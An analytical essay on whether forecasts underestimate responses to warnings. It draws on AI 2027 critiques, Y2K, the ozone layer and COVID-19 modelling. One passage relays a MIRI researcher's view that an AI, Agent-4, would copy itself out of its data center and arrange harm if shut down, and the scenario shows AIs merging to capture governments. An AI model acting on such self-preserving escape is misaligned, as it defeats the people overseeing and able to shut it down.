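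Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. The attacker must not control every local security force, be able to hack all the defenses at once, or dominate information so completely that nobody wants defenses. By 2030 in the race ending, the first and third conditions have clearly failed. The American and Chinese AIs have agreed to merge into a single successor, Consensus-1, which has captured governments and the media. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can put filters in buildings, but by then no second-strongest AI is on humanity's side. Anyone who ordered air filters in 2029 would be buying them from the attacker, which could make sure they didn't work.

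The objection is stronger for late 2027 and 2028. The public has just learned that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control, and OpenBrain's American rivals still have capable models. A frightened French or Indian government could hire one of these rivals to secure its networks and water supply, but the scenario doesn't show anyone trying this.

Daniel Kokotajlo shared Buterin's essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a story inspired by the exchange, Kokotajlo agreed that a later arrival of superintelligence would leave time for more defensive technology. He also challenged Buterin to write his own version of events. That is a reasonable request, because a list of possible defenses can leave out who pays for them and when they arrive. A commenter under the LessWrong post doubted that anyone would build the defenses in advance,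 given that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down risky virus research. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures may look unrealistic to deploy in today's world on a short timeline, but he argues that *AI 2027* doesn't assume today's world, and that technology powerful enough to cover the prairies with solar panels could also install lamps.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors start out three to nine months behind. The group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind, because several developers seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A worried government would then have more AIs to turn to, though the AIs could still make a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*.

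### Too smooth, or too sane?

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* makes nearly the opposite criticism of the scenario. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, but the piece gives one researcher's opinion, not the institute's. The researcher calls the story "unrealistically smooth". It was written by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next, which leads to the same error as planning a building project on the assumption that nothing will go wrong. If a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of passing without a major surprise, the chance of no major surprise at all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The smooth story may still be more likely than any other single story, because things can go wrong in so many different ways.

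The researcher's list of surprises includes a war, a terrorist attack, the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal, and drastic regulation by Congress. Surprises can also speed AI up, but the researcher thinks they can slow it down by more. So far, this criticism would support Schubert's argument, since a story without surprises has probably left out some strong reactions.

But going through the scenario month by month, the researcher finds the actors too responsive. The researcher expects the real world to be less sane, with less "waking up" and less concern for safety. The release of ChatGPT, for instance, was a big shock, and most people concluded only that AI was probably important. After the leak in October 2027, many serious people would call the *New York Times* hyperbolic and go back to worrying about China. The researcher also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping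 would take a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) as seriously as the leaders in the slowdown ending do. Both are used to managing people, and would probably ask for better oversight when the problem required a fundamentally different kind of mind.

Buterin thinks the people in *AI 2027* do too little to protect themselves, while the MIRI researcher thinks they worry too much. Neither has data on how officials behave when they learn of a dangerous AI. Both could be right if most people stayed calm and a few cities and companies built good defenses anyway.

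The MIRI piece also finds that the AI is unresponsive, which discussions of sleepwalk bias tend to overlook. In the scenario, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it. The researcher objects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, which is on the internet, and would know that the committee might shut it down. It would then copy itself elsewhere as a precaution, and might also arrange for something harmful to happen if its owners turned it off. If that's correct, more realistic behavior would make the slowdown ending less likely to succeed, so correcting a scenario for unresponsive actors doesn't always make it more hopeful.

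### Scenarios that choose the reaction in advance

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it includes guesses about what governments would do. In other scenarios, the writers fix some of the reactions at the outset, as the British officials did when they left out their own government's policies. Holden Karnofsky opens a story about misaligned AI on his blog, Cold Takes, by explaining that it is his default picture of events "if people pay little attention" to the risks he has described. Because he states this condition, readers can't fairly accuse him of forgetting that people might pay attention, but they can ask how likely the condition is and whether people would keep paying little attention as events got worse.

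*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each to help policymakers with current decisions. The scenarios differ in the speed of AI progress and in how many developers control the most advanced systems. In the slowest, "The Plateau", a shortage of training data holds progress back, and AI becomes useful for narrow jobs without reaching general intelligence. A government that stays calm in that scenario may be responding sensibly to a smaller danger, but the same calm would need explaining in a scenario where a handful of companies race toward superintelligence. A set of scenarios can therefore show how the right response depends on the technology, which is difficult to do in a single story.

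Governments do act in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which describes the group's plan for a verified slowdown. In the scenario, American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors think the plan is plausible enough to aim for, but Thomas Larsen, who also helped write *AI 2027*, told Axios that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo".

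The plan leaves little room for sleepwalking, but its actors still have to behave believably. Under the agreement, companies in several countries keep developing AI slowly, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. To last until 2040, the agreement has to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036, in which a candidate could promise to leave it in order to bring back jobs or beat China. The MIRI researcher, writing about the similar agreement in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, expected both countries to continue research in secret while appearing to cooperate. Verification is supposed to prevent this. A government that signed the deal and then ignored every later temptation to cheat would be as unresponsive as one that had ignored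 the original danger.

### From examples to a pattern

The charge that AI scenarios systematically leave out reactions rests on examples. Hobbhahn's story supports the charge for public alarm, but less well for regulation, where he does explain what goes wrong. *AI 2027* contradicts it until October 2027 and partly supports it after that. Both are well-known stories that critics chose to discuss, so they can't show how often the fault occurs in the hundreds of other stories about AI. To find out, someone would have to choose scenarios without knowing how their actors behave, then count who reacts to each danger and who doesn't.

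Games could provide another kind of evidence. The MIRI researcher notes that Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* after taking part in many rounds of a tabletop simulation, and encourages him to publish statistics on how they turned out. If each government and company has its own player, the allies stay in the story even when a writer would have lost interest in them. The results would need some adjustment, though, because people playing a game about dangerous AI already know what the danger is, while a real president might be busy with another crisis, such as a hurricane.

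## Are responses to warnings usually underestimated?

Sleepwalk bias is supposed to affect forecasts of every kind of disaster, so it can be tested on warnings from long before the current worry about AI. The results are hard to interpret because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it, or there may never have been much danger.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows, Randers and Meadows described a computer model of the world, which they had built for the Club of Rome, an informal group worried about social and environmental problems. Their main claim, quoted in Purvis's summary of the same title, was that unless people changed the present growth trends, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a "sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry.

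The model, World3, covers the years 1900 to 2100. It tracks population, farming, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources as stocks, like water in tanks, and about 150 equations control the flows between them. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), by a columnist who rebuilt the model line by line, describes the results. With the standard settings, resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. With twice the resources, industry grows larger, and its pollution causes the collapse a few decades later.

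The most careful critique was *Models of Doom*, a book by a group at the University of Sussex. Much of the dispute was about prices and technology. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else. But according to an editor on the book's Wikipedia discussion page, who cites the Sussex critique, resource prices in World3 can rise 80-fold without directly reducing use. Industry spends more on extraction, and consumption falls only when the economy collapses. The Sussex group found that steady technical progress throughout the model could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

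Suppose a mineral would last 250 years at today's rate of use, but the output that requires it grows 3 percent a year.

| Yearly cut in mineral needed per unit of output | Growth in use per year | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3% | 71 years |
| 2% | +1% | 125 years |
| 3% | 0% | 250 years |
| 4% | −1% | Forever |

The date of exhaustion depends mostly on how strongly people react to scarcity, which is exactly what the critics thought World3 had underestimated.

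*Models of Doom* printed a reply defending the *Limits* model. New editions of *Limits* in 1992 and 2004 kept its conclusions and changed the model only slightly. The modelers also said repeatedly that their graphs showed "dynamic tendencies" and were not predictions. I think the run with doubled resources is a better answer, because escaping one limit only lets growth continue until it meets the next. World3 also includes reactions. Its designers had a background in the study of feedback, and overshoot, in which a correction comes too late, was one of their main themes.

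The case of *The Limits to Growth* doesn't support either side yet. Its hundred-year period ends in 2072, and even the standard run doesn't exhaust resources until around the middle of this century. Graham Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the model closely, but the model shows growth in those years. The main claim is also a conditional warning, so a strong response to it wouldn't refute it.

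### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. People feared that power grids, banks and the chips inside many machines would fail. Preparations cost about $100 billion in the United States and perhaps $500 billion worldwide. On January 1, almost nothing serious went wrong.

The countries that seemed unprepared are the most informative part of the case. In September 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February. Yet Italy and Russia had no more trouble than other countries.

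The economist John Quiggin, who was skeptical before the date change, thinks this shows that the danger was small. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004), he argues that most of the money was wasted and that fixing failures as they appeared would have been enough for most systems. He accepts that very poor countries had few computers that could fail, but calls that excuse absurd for Italy. If anything, countries with older machines should have suffered more.

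Quiggin also had an argument that people could have used in advance. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to happen during 1999, as software began to handle dates in the following year, and 65 percent later, or about 1.9 later failures for every one in 1999. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was 1.9 × 0 = 0. This is a little too strong, because seeing no failures in 1999 didn't rule out a few later. If there were going to be three critical failures in total, about one would have been due in 1999, and there would still have been a 27 percent chance of seeing none. But if there were going to be hundreds, some would almost certainly have shown up that year.

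Stuart Umpleby, in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, gives a very different account. When Italy's newly appointed coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with their suppliers in every country where they operated, and apparently nobody had told the Italian government. Countries that started late also had less to do, because those that started early had published which chips were vulnerable. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had done nothing themselves. Even the tiny sum often quoted for Italy, £1.6 million, was only the running cost of its coordinating body, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

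Umpleby and Quiggin disagree about what happened in Eastern Europe. Umpleby describes American and European organizations helping Russian and Ukrainian engineers repair essential equipment, while plant workers ran some power stations by hand. Quiggin writes that the region did little or nothing. The power companies' repair records could have settled the disagreement in 2000.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had worried about Italy and Russia, explained its mistake in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). It thought it might have underestimated how many repairs other countries would make in the last two months of 1999, and how much multinationals would influence the countries they worked in. Underestimating these responses is sleepwalk bias in the strict sense, although it is also a more comfortable explanation than having exaggerated the danger. The committee also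 reported that experts had overestimated how many embedded chips would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected 2 to 3 percent, but by the end of 1999 testing had brought the figure down to 0.001 percent.

Nobody evaluated the program properly, so it is unknown how much of the quiet New Year each error explains. Quiggin thinks the incentives favored spending. A manager who waited risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while one who spent heavily could always credit the spending if nothing did. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, he observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

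### The ozone layer

Scientists can measure the effect of the response much better for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 a paper by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer. In September 1987, 13 years after that first paper, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to control such chemicals, and every country eventually ratified it.

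The ozone-depleting chemicals began to decline in the atmosphere around 2000. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level over the Antarctic has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. However, research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) warns that emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

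In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which these chemicals were never regulated and their production grew by 3 percent every year. That world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By the end of the simulation, the ultraviolet index at midday in summer is three times the level now called extreme. The actual ozone loss at middle latitudes was about 5 to 6 percent, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *What Might Have Been*.

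This comparison has convincing chemistry but assumes that people are extraordinarily passive. Production grows 3 percent a year from 1987 to 2065, which multiplies it by 1.03⁷⁸, or about ten. By 2040 the ozone "hole" covers the whole planet, yet companies keep increasing production of the chemicals that caused it for another 25 years. That assumption is fine for a no-policy baseline. But if the 1987 negotiations had failed, governments would surely have banned CFCs later, so the treaty itself achieved less than the full difference between the two worlds.

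The case therefore shows that a response worked, but not that people had underestimated it. Richard Stolarski, a pioneer of ozone research who worked on the simulation, told NASA that he hadn't expected the protocol to work as well as it did and had been "pretty naive about the politics". That is one scientist's memory from about two decades after the treaty. Written forecasts from the 1980s about whether governments would agree and companies would comply would be much better evidence.

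### Did anyone expect a response that never came?

A reader gave Schubert several counterexamples, including the outbreak of war in 1914, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. By the same standard, these count against his argument only if observers had expected somebody to prevent them.

The comment about 1914 notes that the crisis lasted more than a month and suggests that diplomats could have been expected to resolve it, but it doesn't quote anyone who predicted this at the time. Bond prices from that July would help show what people expected, since investors who foresaw a European war would have sold. In any case, the governments were responsive, and they spread the war by mobilizing their armies because other governments were mobilizing theirs.

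The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half of the people on board. A passenger who assumed that the shipping company had provided enough overestimated what others would do, so that mistake counts as a counterexample. Thinking the ship couldn't sink doesn't count, because that was a mistake about the danger. The crew had more than two and a half hours before the ship sank and still launched many boats with empty seats, but this isn't a counterexample either, because nobody had forecast how the crew would respond.

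The financial crisis is the best of the three examples. The comment describes traders who felt free to be reckless because they believed central banks had solved the problem of recessions. Some economists held a similar view. In 2003 Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, told colleagues that the problem of preventing depressions had been solved for all practical purposes. So people did rely on a response that turned out to be inadequate, and this made them less careful. But part of their mistake was failing to see the danger. Schubert lists the crisis among the disasters that were hard to see coming, and once it was obvious, governments and central banks carried out enormous rescues.

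### Why lists of disasters prove little

Scott Adams's law of slow-moving disasters, which Schubert declined to endorse, rests on four examples: Malthus's famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. Other readers of *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* criticized these examples. Adams thought the debt problem was shrinking because the deficit was, but a smaller deficit still adds to the debt. The peaceful end of the Soviet Union surprised nearly everyone, so it is an odd example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it.

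The reader who defended Malthus was right that Malthus didn't simply predict worldwide famine. He thought that hunger, disease and war could hold population down, but so could later marriage and fewer births. In *Limits of Limits to Growth*, More quotes a less conditional claim, in which Malthus calls population's tendency to outgrow the food supply "one of the general laws of animated nature". The two claims are compatible if the pressure is permanent and famine is only one of the things that can relieve it. Either way, a general tendency without a date or a probability can't be scored as a failed forecast.

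The opposite law is just as easy to support. A Wilson Center report on slow threats says that such problems "seldom galvanize people to action", because human brains did not evolve to notice them. Adams could cite the ozone layer in response, the Wilson Center collapsed fisheries, and both could keep adding examples indefinitely.

Suppose there have been a hundred serious warnings. Twenty ended in disaster, forty concerned real dangers that people averted, and forty concerned dangers that were never real. A historian who remembers 18 of the disasters but only 8 of the averted ones will count failures in 69 percent of the remembered cases, although people failed in only a third of the cases where the danger was real. A writer who collects only predictions of doom that didn't come true will draw from the other eighty warnings and conclude that things always work out.

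People remember disasters that happened better than ones that were averted, because an averted disaster leaves no victims to count. The engineer who fixed a hospital's computers in 1998 can't point to any particular patient who would have died. For the very largest disasters, the bias is reversed. Adams lists nuclear war as a danger humanity avoided, but nobody would be left to make the list if a war had killed everyone.

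### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with a sample of warnings chosen without regard to outcome, such as a random draw from all the warnings of large-scale harm, including forgotten ones, that witnesses gave to the US Congress between 1950 and 2000. For each warning, researchers would record the date and the probability the forecaster gave to a serious response, separately from the probability of disaster. Few old warnings contain such numbers, so several readers who didn't know what happened next would have to estimate them from the wording and drop the cases where the forecaster had no discernible view.

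A second group, who hadn't seen the forecasts, would then code what people did within a fixed period, such as ten years. They would need rules for what counts as a serious response, to distinguish holding a conference from repairing a power station. If forecasters expected a response in 60 percent of cases on average and one came in 75 percent, the sleepwalk bias would be 15 percentage points. With about 33 independent cases, that gap would exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A gap of 5 points would require about 300. Warnings about the year 2000 bug in fifty countries wouldn't count as fifty independent cases, since they shared most of their assumptions.

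This test compares the repairs forecasters expected Italian utilities to make with the repairs the utilities made. It can show whether forecasters underestimated Italy's response without settling whether the lights would have gone out without the repairs. That question has kept the argument about the bug going for 25 years, and it matters a great deal for deciding whether the money was well spent.

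Nobody seems to have run such a test. A commenter under Schubert's post suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings but thought this would be hard. Umpleby called the year 2000 bug a large social experiment, since every society faced the same threat at the same time, and urged researchers to compare how countries responded. The Senate committee published a long analysis of other countries' readiness in September 1999, so a researcher could still start by checking its assessments against any surviving repair records.

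## What did the response to COVID-19 show?

COVID-19 is a better test than the year 2000 bug because it was certainly dangerous, while people still disagree about whether the bug ever was very dangerous. Many people also wrote down their expectations early on, and phone records show how the public then behaved. In the first half of 2020, two writers on AI risk drew very different lessons from the pandemic.

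### Wasted warnings

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna questioned the common hope that a slow takeoff would be safer. She used Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff is supposed to give institutions the chance to learn from earlier accidents, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three advantages with COVID-19 and that most failed to use any of them.

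Governments had dealt with SARS, a related disease, in 2003, but didn't apply the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most didn't stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, since skeptics can say each new advance isn't real AI. She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

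Official inquiries later confirmed much of her account. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019. On January 30 it declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Its expert committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they acted strongly. Many governments did little until March, when their hospitals were beginning to fill. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month." It says governments waited because most didn't appreciate the threat and because, while its size was uncertain, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting.

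The Panel also describes a much longer failure. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions wrote 16 reports on how to prepare for the next one, and most of their recommendations were never carried out. This is better evidence for Krakovna's argument than a two-month delay, which is very long when infections double every four days but might do little harm in a takeoff that lasts for years. Governments had a decade to act on those reports, so the speed of the virus does not excuse this failure.

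The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognized the threat early and reacted comprehensively, such as South Korea, New Zealand and Vietnam, did much better than those that waited. Several Asian countries had reorganized their health agencies after SARS, and some countries that had fought Ebola also used that experience. Official preparedness scores didn't predict which countries would do well. The United States, for example, had the highest overall score on one well-known index.

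In Britain, Heather Hallett's public inquiry called the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025)). According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, during the school holiday in February 2020 the Cabinet did not meet and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee. On March 16, ministers advised people to keep their distance, and on March 23 they ordered a lockdown.

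The UK's four governments then repeated the mistake of acting too late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened, or possibly prevented, England's second national lockdown in November. That winter, all four governments let the more infectious Alpha variant reach critical levels before they acted, although the threat was "entirely foreseeable". They had learned from this by the time the Delta variant arrived in March 2021, and they postponed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first.

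Krakovna saw a similar pattern when she returned to her post after Omicron had spread. She still endorsed the argument, and added that Britain had delayed its Alpha lockdown because politicians didn't want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that accidents with narrow AI systems could teach institutions to respond, at least to warning signs similar to those they had seen before. Britain took about a year and three late reactions to learn, and learning this way is only possible if the first mistakes are survivable.

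### What did a week's delay cost?

Hallett concluded that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1, 2020. The figure comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021).

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by July 1, 2020 | 95 percent range |
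|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| March 23 (actual) | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week mattered so much because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial College London's COVID-19 team, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week.

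Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of Britain's statistics regulator that the Inquiry's summary described the estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths as something modeling had "established". That word was too strong, because the range in the table runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Humpherson also learned from Ferguson that the model had moved the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier along with the legal lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated effect of moving both a week earlier, and it doesn't show how much the law alone would have achieved. The Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" was too definitive but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

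Critics quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* also objected to mixing the effects of legal restrictions with those of voluntary changes in behavior. They were wrong to add that the modeling had never appeared in a scientific journal, because Knock and colleagues published theirs in one in 2021. Knock and colleagues give a better reason for caution. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, so the second wave could have been larger unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

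A separate model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimates that acting a week earlier could have prevented about 34,000 deaths by June 1 and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. This model also shifts the voluntary measures a week earlier. The exact number is uncertain, but showing that the delay was harmless would take a very different kind of evidence.

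### Forecasts that were too dark

Sammy Martin agreed that most governments had been slow, but his *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (June 2020) gives dates and numbers for forecasts that underestimated how forcefully everyone would eventually react.

On March 1, the computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. By June, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1 percent. On March 19, the economist Robin Hanson warned against expecting much from governments that merely copied "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later, New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their outbreaks by copying only parts of that policy. British government modelers expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, but it never did. The health security expert Tara Kirk Sell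 said she had doubted that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

Dai's forecast is the most dramatic of these, but only part of its error was about behavior. Half the world was about 3.9 billion people, so he was assuming that 5 to 20 percent of those infected would die. Early data seemed to show that 10 to 20 percent of patients needed a hospital bed and that most of them would die without one. The true share needing a bed was much lower, and Martin later put it at about 2.3 percent for Britain. He estimated that about 2 percent of infected people would have died even with overwhelmed hospitals. At that rate, Dai's forecast would have been 78 million deaths, even if nobody had stayed at home. Most of the error in his upper figure therefore came from overestimating how deadly the disease was, rather than from sleepwalk bias.

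The other examples are clearer, because they concern what governments would do and whether people would comply. The vaccines are another good example, though Martin wrote too early to use it. According to the Independent Panel, experts in April 2020 thought it optimistic to expect a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Britain approved one that December, about eight months later. This fast reaction did depend on preparation. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, governments and charities had set up a fund for vaccines against likely epidemics. By January 20, 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, the fund was backing its first COVID-19 candidates.

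Martin called the late, strong reaction he had seen the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a line in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". He thought people can't keep it up once the danger recedes. In his view, the reaction couldn't make up for the weeks lost in February, but it ruled out some of the worst outcomes that had seemed likely in early March.

Professional forecasters seem to have allowed for this. Martin notes that predictions from Good Judgment's best forecasters and the forecasting site Metaculus were consistently below 10 million deaths worldwide. (The official toll stayed below that, although estimates that include unrecorded deaths are well above it.) So the error he describes was common among worried amateurs and some government advisers, but people with a good forecasting record largely avoided it. In the comments, Schubert quoted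 an economist friend who thought economists often made the opposite mistake, by using models in which people take the future fully into account.

### Fear or law?

The most famous projections of the pandemic came from Report 9, which Ferguson's team at Imperial College published on March 16, 2020. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These baseline figures assumed that governments imposed no controls and that people didn't change their behavior on their own. Report 9 called this unlikely.

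Epidemiologists had seen the same omission produce bad forecasts before COVID-19. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* gives the example of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which stayed far below predictions from models that included various official containment measures but left out people changing their habits without being told to.

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured how much of the change in American behavior was due to legal restrictions. It used phone location data on customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by about 60 percent between the start of March and mid-April.

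Comparing places before and after a lockdown would exaggerate the law's effect, because a rise in deaths both frightens customers and prompts officials to act. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same commuting area on opposite sides of a border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and only slightly more on the side with the order. The law explained about 7 points of the 60-point drop.

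Other patterns in the data suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits started falling before most of the orders took effect and fell further where more people had died. Customers moved from busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. When some places lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5 percent.

The study may understate the effect of government action. An order in Illinois could have alarmed people in Iowa, and any response to a warning from a president or governor counts as private choice because the warning reached both sides of the border. The study also measured visits rather than infections. Still, a scenario in which people carry on shopping until the government stops them would have been badly wrong about March 2020.

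Knock and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that lockdown was by far the most effective control measure in England. But in their model, the trend in transmission can change only on the dates of major policy changes. If frightened people began staying at home on some other day, the model would attribute much of the effect to the nearest policy. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths and the use of intensive care in Britain had peaked by April 10, earlier than policymakers had expected. Deaths typically came about three weeks after infection, so new infections may have peaked around March 20, three days before the legal lockdown. This rough estimate fits the American evidence that many people changed their behavior before they were ordered to.

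### A model with frightened people in it

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. R₀ is the value of R at the start, when nobody is immune or has changed their behavior. Knock and colleagues estimated R₀ at 2.8 for England.

If behavior is fixed, R stays near R₀ until enough people have become immune. With R₀ = 3, infections peak only when two-thirds of the population has caught the virus. Now suppose that people become more careful as deaths rise. Let D be the number of daily deaths per million people, and let k measure how strongly people respond to it:

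R = R₀ · exp(−kD)

With k = 0.1, each additional daily death per million cuts transmission by a little under 10 percent. When D is low, R is above 1 and deaths rise. When D is high, R is below 1 and deaths fall. The epidemic settles where R = 1:

1 = R₀ · exp(−kD), so D = ln(R₀) / k

With R₀ = 3 and k = 0.1, this gives ln(3)/0.1, or about 11 deaths per million each day. In a country of 67 million people, that is roughly 740 deaths a day. The result has the same form as the self-consistent forecasts discussed earlier: 11 is the only level of danger that provokes exactly enough caution to keep itself constant. (As people gain immunity, the level slowly drops.)

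This may explain why R kept returning to about 1 in the United States, a coincidence that puzzled people at the time because R could have landed anywhere between 0 and 3. Martin attributed it to a control system, like a thermostat, in which people relax when cases fall and get scared when cases rise. *A computational cognitive model of behaviors and decisions that modulate pandemic transmission* describes the same pattern in virtually all regions, with R falling rapidly and then swinging around 1.

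In the formula, daily deaths depend more on caution than on how infectious the virus is. Doubling k halves daily deaths from 11 to 5.5, while doubling R₀ from 3 to 6 only raises them to 18.

The formula also complicates Martin's hope that a few extra government measures, added to what people already do, could be decisive. Suppose a law cuts R₀ from 3 to 2. Deaths settle at ln(2)/0.1, or about 7, which is 37 percent lower than without the law. But people relax as deaths fall, so R returns to 1, and anyone who looked only at R would think the law had achieved nothing. To end the epidemic, the law would have to push R₀ below 1 and keep it there, as the strictest lockdowns did. This is also a reason not to conclude from Goolsbee and Syverson's data that lockdowns saved few lives, since two places could see the same fall in shopping while one had far fewer deaths.

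So far, people in the model react to the current danger. In reality they react to deaths, which reflect infections from several weeks earlier. The table shows the effect of this delay. It divides the epidemic into rounds of infection and lists the daily deaths per million that each round will cause, with R₀ at 3 and k at 0.1. "Prompt" means that people respond to the latest round, and "late" means that they respond to the one before it.

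| Round | Fixed behavior | Prompt reaction | Late reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 27 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 81 | 11.0 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 243 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| 7 | – | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 8 | – | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| 9 | – | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | – | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| 11 | – | 11.0 | 22.5 |

If people don't change their behavior, deaths triple every round until immunity slows the growth soon after round 6. If people react promptly, deaths rise to 11 and stay there. If they react late, deaths overshoot to 24 in round 5, because people are still responding to the 7.9 deaths of round 3 when deaths have already reached 17.7. Then everyone stays home too long, deaths drop to 3, people go out again and a second wave begins. Deaths still average about 11 over a full wave, but hospitals have to cope with the peak of 24.

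Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) studied this with a more realistic model in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*. They used a different formula for caution, in which transmission halves when deaths reach a chosen level. With R₀ = 3 and that level set at 5 daily deaths per million, their formula gives a plateau of about 6 to 10, depending on how sharply people react. As in the simpler model, the epidemic levels off long before most people are immune. When they lengthened the average hospital stay before death from 7 days to 28, the waves grew larger.

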